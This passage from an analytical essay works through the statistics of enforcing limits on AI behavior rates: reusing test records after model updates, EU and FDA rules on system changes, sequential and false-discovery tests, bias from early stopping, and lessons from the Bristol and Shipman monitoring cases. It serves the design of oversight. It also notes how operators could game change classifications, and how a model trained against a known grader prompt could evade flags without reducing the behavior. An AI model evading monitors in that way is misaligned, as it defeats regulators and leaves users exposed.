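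With t at 90%, 69 million failure-free miles are enough to show at 95% confidence that the old version is as safe as a human driver. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse than the old one, the new version needs no further miles. If the assessor is 99% sure, it needs about 19 million, and if 80% sure, about 170 million, which is more than the old version needed. With the same beliefs and a limit of 10 per 100,000 conversations, the old version would need about 7,500 clean conversations. The new version would need none if the assessor is certain, about 2,100 if 99% sure, and about 18,500 if 80% sure.

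At 80% confidence, a longer clean record for the old version eventually increases the testing the new one needs. In the worst case, a better record gives more weight to the possibility that the old version was exceptional and the update made it worse. Zhao and colleagues describe such a record as "too good to be true".

The result therefore depends heavily on the value of c, which is hard to justify. A developer could point to its history of updates, but by the rule of three it would need about 300 earlier updates, none of them harmful, to show with 95% confidence that c is at least 99%. It would also need to have measured the violation rate before and after each update precisely enough to tell whether the update was harmful.

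*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, a short paper from August 2026, shows how little an old record may be worth even under favorable assumptions. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao considered a self-driving car that had operated in a city in autumn and winter and would now operate there in spring and summer. The claim to support was that the car's probability of failure in a scenario, meaning one stretch of driving, was below one in 1,000. They assumed 80% prior confidence for each season that this probability was below one in 10,000, and 90% confidence that the warmer season was no more dangerous than the colder one. The 90% figure drew on the share of scenarios with adverse conditions, which was 9% in the warmer season and 14% in the colder one.

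In this calculation, 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old season replaced about 120 from the new one. With 200 new scenarios complete, adding the 1,000 old ones raised the worst-case confidence from 84% to about 90%. More old scenarios would have added little, because the remaining doubt was about how the two seasons compared.

The example is a numerical illustration, not a road trial, and it varies the environment but not the software. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work. The exchange rate can't carry over to a retrained language model, for which 90% confidence of no deterioration would be much harder to defend than a comparison of the weather. The example also contains no failures, whereas a language model in wide use almost always has some.

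Other assumptions can make the reused evidence look stronger than it is. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, found that ignoring the clustering of failures can make an assessment extremely optimistic. Reusing the old record carries that error into the assessment of the new version. Missing detail can also make an assessment too optimistic. For example, a log may show that a self-driving car's monitor made a mistake, but not whether it raised a false alarm or missed a real danger. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, show that such records can support dangerously optimistic claims even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. In their example, the log stores the software's version with every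 decision. An AI overseer needs a log with at least that detail, because a single running total cannot be divided among versions afterward.

### How European and American law treat changes

The EU's AI Act has a legal version of the reset. If someone makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk AI system, the law treats the result as a new system that needs a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the act's requirements. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, explains that a modification is substantial if the initial assessment did not foresee it and it either affects compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or changes the system's intended purpose.

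A new assessment can reuse some of the old evidence. The Commission's general guide to product rules, which the AI Act's concept draws on, says that companies needn't repeat tests on aspects that a modification leaves unaffected. This rarely helps with a violation rate measured across all traffic, because a new model can change any of the answers.

CERRE gives several cases that the definition leaves unclear. A company that screens job applicants might retrain its system on the latest twelve months of applications, lower the score required for the shortlist, or receive a new underlying model from its supplier. Lowering the required score involves no new code or training data, but it may change who is at risk of unfair treatment. In another case, a hospital makes a planned update to its system for estimating surgical risk. A separate system that warns of deteriorating patients uses those estimates,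 and it may perform worse even though nobody has modified it. A compliance record shouldn't continue automatically when a system that supplies inputs to the system under test has changed, even if the system under test has kept its version number.

These rules were not yet in force for high-risk systems in late 2026. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg gives the new deadlines as December 2, 2027, for systems that the act classifies by use, and August 2, 2028, for those in regulated products. The European Commission's *Article 96*, which reproduces the text as amended by July 27, 2026, also requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification. CERRE described these guidelines in June as forthcoming. The definition also fits general-purpose chatbots poorly, because they usually have no initial conformity assessment to serve as a baseline.

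In December 2022, Congress gave the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explicit authority to approve changes to medical devices in advance. Under guidance the FDA finalized in December 2024, the maker of an AI-enabled device can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the planned changes, explains how the maker will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorizes the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new submission for each, as long as it follows the plan.

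Both systems treat foreseen changes more leniently than unforeseen ones. The AI Act does this partly through an exception for systems that keep learning in use, if the provider determined the changes in advance and documented them. CERRE points out that providers can therefore choose strategically how broadly to define the initial assessment. An operator could list so many possible changes that almost nothing would count as unforeseen. The American plan is harder to broaden in this way because it requires a test with acceptance criteria for each modification. But Pacchiardi and colleagues doubt that anyone will soon be able to predict how far a given amount of further training will change a model's behavior, so a developer's plan for a language model can commit to running a test but can't promise what the result will be.

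Both laws specify when a company needs a new approval. Neither was written to cover what happens to a running count of violations, so a rule on behavior rates would have to cover that separately.

### A rule for classifying changes

A workable rule could keep one record for the service, which no update resets, and a second record for the current version. The operator would log every change and classify it before release. The class would determine only what happens to the second record:

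| Change | Example | Record for the current version |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot alter any output | New storage format | Continues |
| Only blocks finished answers | Additional output filter | Continues after the overseer re-scores stored conversations |
| Minor, and of a kind the rule lists in advance | Typo corrected in the system prompt | Continues |
| Anything else | Retraining, new tools, removal of a filter | Starts again |

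If an update started a new record, the overseer could require more grading or a limited release until the operator had shown that the new version complied. An operator that called its update a new system to escape a bad record would also lose the benefit of a good one. If the operator failed to log a change and the overseer discovered it, the operator could not use that change to ask for a reset.

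Minor changes can add up, so the rule should compare each version with the last one that completed a test, not with its immediate predecessor. Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend a measure of distance for this purpose. They score a model on several capabilities and add up the absolute differences between its old and new scores, and they leave the threshold to policymakers. If ten updates each move a score by one point in the same direction, the total is ten points, even if no single update looks important. For a rate limit, the measure would also have to cover how often the model misbehaves, because a model can keep all its capabilities while becoming more likely to break a rule.

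The most obvious objection is that the size of a change is a poor guide to its effect. Anthropic's short instruction limiting the length of Claude Code's answers passed several weeks of internal testing before a broader evaluation showed a drop in performance. An operator also can't easily prove that a change is harmless, since comparing two versions takes even more conversations than testing one against the limit. The list of minor changes would therefore rest on judgment. Relying on judgment is more tolerable if the old record continues in full, including violations, because an operator with a bad record then gains nothing by calling a large change small. An operator with a good record would still benefit from doing so, because it would avoid the new test.

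Requiring a new record after each update can also discourage repairs. Retraining is sometimes the only lasting remedy for a dangerous behavior, but an operator might leave the faulty model in place if every retrained model had to start under restrictions. The overseer could allow an urgent repair to replace the old version immediately and test it afterward, but operators would then have a reason to call ordinary releases urgent repairs.

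Requiring the operator to show 30,000 conversations without a violation would hold back compliant systems too. A version with a violation rate of half the limit would pass only about 22% of the time. A longer test that tolerates a few violations would be fairer, but it could take weeks at a small service, which might never finish a test if it kept updating its model.

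## From a crossed boundary to a finding of breach

When the evidence against a system crosses the boundary for a breach, the overseer knows that a complying system would rarely produce such a record. Alpha accounts only for chance, so before finding a breach the overseer must also be confident that the conversations came from the traffic the limit covers, that the grader labeled them correctly, and that one user's burst of violations didn't inflate the count. The finding applies only to the period tested, because past evidence doesn't guarantee how a system will behave later.

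### Alpha is not the probability of compliance

Suppose an overseer tests 100 systems, of which 5 run at double the limit and 95 exactly at it. With alpha at 1% and a 90% chance of detecting each breach, the overseer will on average make 4.5 correct declarations and 0.95 false ones. About 17% of the declared breaches are then false. The percentage depends heavily on how many systems were in breach to begin with:

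| Systems in breach, out of 100 | Correct declarations | False declarations | Share of declarations that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 52% |
| 5 | 4.5 | 0.95 | 17% |
| 20 | 18 | 0.80 | 4% |
| 50 | 45 | 0.50 | 1% |

The statistician David Spiegelhalter makes the same calculation for scientific research in *The Art of Statistics*. If 1,000 studies each use a 5% significance level and have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, but only a tenth of them are looking for an effect that exists, they will produce 125 "discoveries", 36% of them false. A significance level of 0.5% would reduce that to about 5%. Confusing the two probabilities is known as the prosecutor's fallacy, and journalists often commit it. When physicists announced the Higgs boson with a p-value of about 1 in 3.5 million, *Forbes* reported that figure as the chance that the particle was not the Higgs.

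To calculate the probability of a breach, an overseer needs the odds of one before the test. If 5 systems in 100 are in breach, those odds are 5 to 95. A likelihood ratio of 100 raises them to 500 to 95, a probability of 84%. But nobody knows how many AI systems exceed a given limit, and an operator could fairly object to being judged by the conduct of others.

The 17% is also pessimistic, because it is calculated as if every complying system ran exactly at the limit. A system at half the limit has less than a one in ten million chance of failing the fixed plan of 186,000 conversations. If most complying systems were that far below the limit, nearly all declarations would be correct.

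### Many limits and many systems

A provider may have to meet 20 limits at once, on behaviors from fabricating facts to giving weapons advice. Independent tests, each with an alpha of 1%, could give the provider an 18% chance of at least one false declaration of breach. Dividing alpha by 20 keeps that chance to at most 1%, but when a behavior occurs at double its limit, the betting test then takes about 197,000 conversations on average instead of 119,000.

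The alternative is to control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of declarations that are false. A procedure called e-BH does this with the gamblers' winnings. For m tests and a permitted rate of q, the overseer ranks the gamblers by wealth and finds the largest number k for which the k richest each have at least

m / (k × q) dollars

The overseer then declares those k breaches. With 20 limits and a false discovery rate of 10%, declaring one breach requires $200, declaring two requires $100 for each, and declaring four requires $50 for each.

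This method works regardless of how the tests are related, as Lindon points out in describing software tests that monitor hundreds of measurements at once. Tests of AI behavior will often be related, because a weakened filter or a faulty grader can raise several violation rates together.

*Statistical methods for healthcare regulation* (Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues, 2012) describes a much larger version of the problem, faced by Britain's hospital regulators. Their system could follow about 1,200 groups of patients in each of 160 hospital organizations, which required nearly 200,000 CUSUMs. With so many charts, some hospitals were bound to have real problems, so the researchers thought it inappropriate to try to prevent every false alarm and preferred to control the false discovery rate. But the thresholds then changed with the data, which was hard to justify to a general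 audience. Since keeping the false discovery rate below 10% usually led to a p-value threshold near 0.001, they fixed the threshold there. The system produced about 30 alerts a quarter.

Moving thresholds are a more serious problem when a declaration leads to a penalty. Suppose the gambler for one of a provider's limits has $50. e-BH declares a breach of that limit if three other gamblers also have $50, but not if those three have nothing. If the overseer applied the procedure across providers, one company's fine could depend on its competitors' records. Controlling the false discovery rate is therefore better for choosing which systems to investigate, and dividing alpha is better for imposing penalties.

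Dividing alpha lengthens the test relatively little, because the length grows only with the logarithm of the threshold. For Britain's roughly 25,000 family doctors, Spiegelhalter suggests dividing 5% by 25,000, which gives an alpha of 1 in 500,000. In the running example, a betting test that strict would need about 340,000 conversations on average to detect a system at double the limit. That is less than three times as many as with an alpha of 1%, which is 5,000 times larger.

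### Why an early stop overstates the rate

When a test stops early because the count is high, the system has usually had more violations than its true rate would produce on average. In the SPRT for the running example, the observed rate at a declaration depends almost entirely on when the test stops. A declaration after 25,000 conversations requires 11 violations, a rate of 44 per 100,000. After 50,000 conversations it requires 14, or 28 per 100,000, and after 100,000 it requires 21. A system whose true rate is 20 per 100,000 could produce any of these figures.

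Scheduled inspections have the same bias. With the Pocock-type cut-offs, a system with a true rate of 20 per 100,000 has about a 21% chance of failing the first inspection, after 50,000 conversations. When it fails, its observed rate averages 29 per 100,000. If the fine is proportional to the excess over the limit of 10, the operator pays on average for an excess of 19 instead of the true excess of 10.

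The bias can also make a useless repair look effective. If the operator releases an update that changes nothing, and the overseer compares the new rate with the rate at the alarm, the rate will appear to fall on average from 29 to 20, or about 31%.

Chance can also make a target too strict. In 2004 the British government told hospitals to cut bloodstream infections with MRSA, a drug-resistant bacterium, and based each hospital's targets on its count in a single year. Taunton and Somerset had 37 cases in 2002–03 but only 23 in the following year, which was the baseline. According to Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues, it had 40, 41, 38 and 17 cases in the next four years, and so missed its target in three of them. An AI rule that based an operator's future target on one good quarter would carry the same risk.

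It is fairer to use the test only to decide whether there was a breach, and to base the penalty on a rate estimated from a separate random sample of fixed size. If graders find 40 violations in 200,000 new conversations, the estimate is 20 per 100,000, with a 95% confidence interval of about 14 to 27. Without a new sample, the overseer could base the fine on the lower end of the confidence sequence, which accounts for early stopping. This protects the operator but makes the fine lenient. With 100 violations in 500,000 conversations, the lower end is 13.3 per 100,000, so the operator would pay for only a third of the estimated excess.

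### Bristol and Shipman

Two British medical scandals led statisticians to ask how much earlier a sequential test could have raised an alarm. At the Bristol Royal Infirmary, too many babies died after heart surgery in the 1980s and 1990s. The early figures cited in the Bristol Inquiry were unclear. In its report for 1987, the unit gave a death rate of 26.5% for open-heart surgery on children under one, close to the national figure of 21.8%. A year later its rate for this age group was 37.9%. The other scandal involved Harold Shipman, a family doctor near Manchester who murdered at least 215 patients between 1975 and 1998.

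*Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests* (Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues, 2003) applies the SPRT to past records from the Bristol and Shipman cases and from a team of heart surgeons in London. For Bristol, the test could have raised an alarm after the 1991 national register of heart operations was published. For Shipman, the date was either 1985 or 1997, depending on the source of the data and the doctors he was compared with, so the choice of comparison could matter far more than the choice of alpha. The London surgeons showed no significant departure from the expected death rate.

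*The Art of Statistics* describes one version of the test, which used data on patients over 64 who died at home or in Shipman's practice. It compared the death rate expected from his colleagues' records with double that rate, using three pairs of boundaries with alpha and beta both set at 1 in 100, 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million. The evidence crossed even the strictest boundary in 1985 for women alone, and in 1984 for women and men together. Spiegelhalter and his colleagues told the public inquiry that an investigation and prosecution in 1984 could have saved about 175 lives.

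Nobody could have run the test at the time, however, because no one had data on death rates among individual doctors' patients, so Spiegelhalter and Best (2004), in *Shipman's statistical legacy*, call Shipman detectable "only theoretically". They also question what an alarm would have meant, because patients' death rates varied more than thirtyfold between doctors even after adjustment for age.

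A pilot study then applied CUSUMs to 1990s data on 1,009 family doctors. *Following Shipman* reports that Shipman and 32 others crossed the alarm threshold. *Could maths have caught Shipman?* (Thomas, 2003) reports that Shipman and 11 others crossed it when the chart was set to detect a much larger excess. Many of those 11 doctors' patients had died in care homes, which probably explained the doctors' high death rates. A later monitoring pilot immediately identified a doctor with a higher death rate than Shipman's. He worked in a seaside town with many retirement homes and helped his patients to die at home instead of in a hospital.

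The doctors' patients really did die more often than expected, which set off these alarms, but the doctors had done nothing wrong. A smaller alpha would not have protected them, because alpha limits only the errors that come from chance. Thomas quotes the researchers' advice to treat monitoring as the start of an audit "rather than recrimination".

Alarms can agree better with official judgments when the aim is to assess results rather than to find a criminal. *Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system* applied the SPRT to 23,020 heart-bypass admissions in Massachusetts, with alpha at 5% and beta at 10%. Across 83 yearly hospital records, the test raised 6 alarms, and the state's reports identified 5 cases of unusually high mortality.

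A doctor's death rate was only indirect evidence of murder, but when a limit on an AI's behavior rate covers all traffic, exceeding it is itself the violation. This holds even if riskier requests from users explain the rise. Only objections to the measurement, such as a grader's false flags, can defeat a finding of breach.

### What to do after an alarm

The overseer can declare a breach at once, confirm the result on fresh data, or investigate the causes first. Declaring at once makes sense if chance is the only remaining doubt, since the rule already accepts a 1% risk of a false alarm. Delay also harms users. At double the limit, a service with a million conversations a day produces 100 more violations a day than the limit allows. But declaring at once would be hard to defend if the alarm came from a CUSUM, whose false alarms are described by an average run length instead of an alpha.

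A confirmation test greatly reduces the number of false declarations. Suppose that after each alarm, graders label another 100,000 conversations, and the overseer declares a breach only if they find at least 16 violations. A system at the limit has about a 5% chance of failing this second test, and a system at double the limit has an 84% chance. Among the 100 systems described earlier, correct declarations would fall from 4.5 to 3.8 and false ones from 0.95 to about 0.05. About 1% of declarations would then be false, instead of 17%.

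At 10,000 graded conversations a day, however, the second test takes ten days. In that time the service produces about 1,000 violations more than the limit allows. The overseer also has a 16% chance of dropping a correct alarm.

A stricter first test would protect against chance with fewer conversations than adding a confirmation test. When the true rate is double the limit, a betting test with an alpha of 0.05%, about the combined error rate of the two tests, takes 197,000 conversations on average. A betting test at 1% followed by the confirmation takes about 219,000 and misses more breaches. Fresh data are worth the extra conversations mainly when different people grade them, because a grader that wrongly flagged harmless conversations the first time will probably do it again. The new conversations also provide a fairer estimate of the rate for setting the penalty.

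The fresh sample should come from the version that triggered the alarm. If the operator has since repaired the system, this may mean using stored conversations. Stored conversations can also shorten the wait if the overseer can hire more graders. More graders wouldn't help in finance, where Solozobov notes that confirming a suspected problem can take six months or more.

The medical cases are the best argument for investigating causes first. Britain's hospital regulator checked each alert for record-keeping errors and unusual patient mixes before approaching the hospital. Between August 2007 and July 2008, it received 85 alerts and pursued 42. In 2009–10, about 30% of the alerts it handled led a hospital to adopt an improvement plan.

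But an investigation also gives the organization under suspicion a chance to delay. The Mid Staffordshire hospital trust had triggered alerts for several kinds of patients since mid-2007, but it repeatedly blamed errors in how staff coded patient records, and a formal investigation began only in March 2008. Spiegelhalter and colleagues report that the investigators found sustained excess mortality and many organizational failures. An AI operator could similarly blame the grader for months, and it would often know more about the system than the overseer.

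Software companies avoid much of this delay by acting before they know the cause. In the tests Lindon describes, Netflix stops releasing an update as soon as the evidence shows that performance has worsened. Engineers then look for the code responsible. Lindon expects AI agents to do more of this work by proposing a cause, changing the code and running a new test.

An AI overseer could also require protective action before assigning blame. After an alarm, the operator would have to take a reversible step, such as restoring the previous version or limiting the feature involved. The overseer would then check the measurement by a fixed deadline, using different graders and a fresh sample. If the check confirmed the breach, the finding would stand, even if nobody had yet explained the cause. The cause would still matter for choosing a remedy and could reduce the penalty.

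Even a temporary restriction can hurt a complying operator, and restoring an old version may bring back a security flaw. If the behavior is mild, it might be better to leave the service alone while graders check the result. But ten days of excess violations would usually be worse than ten days of unnecessary restrictions when the behavior could injure people.

### Who sets the error rates, and when

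Alpha and beta determine how the harm from mistakes is shared between operators and users. The public authority that sets the limit should therefore choose them, along with p1, before anyone grades a conversation. An overseer who could choose alpha afterward could justify almost any decision. In the fixed plan of 186,000 conversations, for example, 25 violations would be enough for a declaration at the 10% level but not at the 1% level. According to the James Lind Library, McPherson similarly wanted the protocols of medical trials in 1974 to state the number and timing of the planned looks at the data.

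The authority can choose different error rates for different consequences. For the MRSA targets, the regulator published two thresholds in advance. A hospital "underachieved" if its count was more than one standard deviation above its target, and "failed" if it was more than three above. A hospital whose underlying rate was exactly on target had about a 16% chance of crossing the lower threshold and a 0.1% chance of crossing the higher one.

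In a year with 200,000 graded conversations, the same error rates would mean more grading at 25 violations and a penalty at 36. A system at double the limit would reach 36 violations about 76% of the time. Tolerances like these could let a hospital miss its target and still pass. Spiegelhalter and colleagues argue that this is not leniency, because the target concerns patients' underlying risk, which the count measures only imperfectly.

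Before the test, the overseer or an independent body should choose the grader and fix its instructions, after giving the operator a chance to contest them. Reviewers should settle disputed labels without knowing whether one more violation would cross the boundary.

Publishing everything in advance could help an operator game the test. The hospital regulator released some of its screening data only after finishing its inspections. An AI overseer could similarly publish the error rates, the boundaries and the definition of a violation at the start, but keep the grader's exact prompt confidential and let an independent reviewer inspect it. A developer that knew the prompt could train its model to avoid the grader's flags without reducing the behavior itself. If the authority later changes an error rate or the overseer replaces the grader, the change should apply only to conversations that nobody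 has graded yet.
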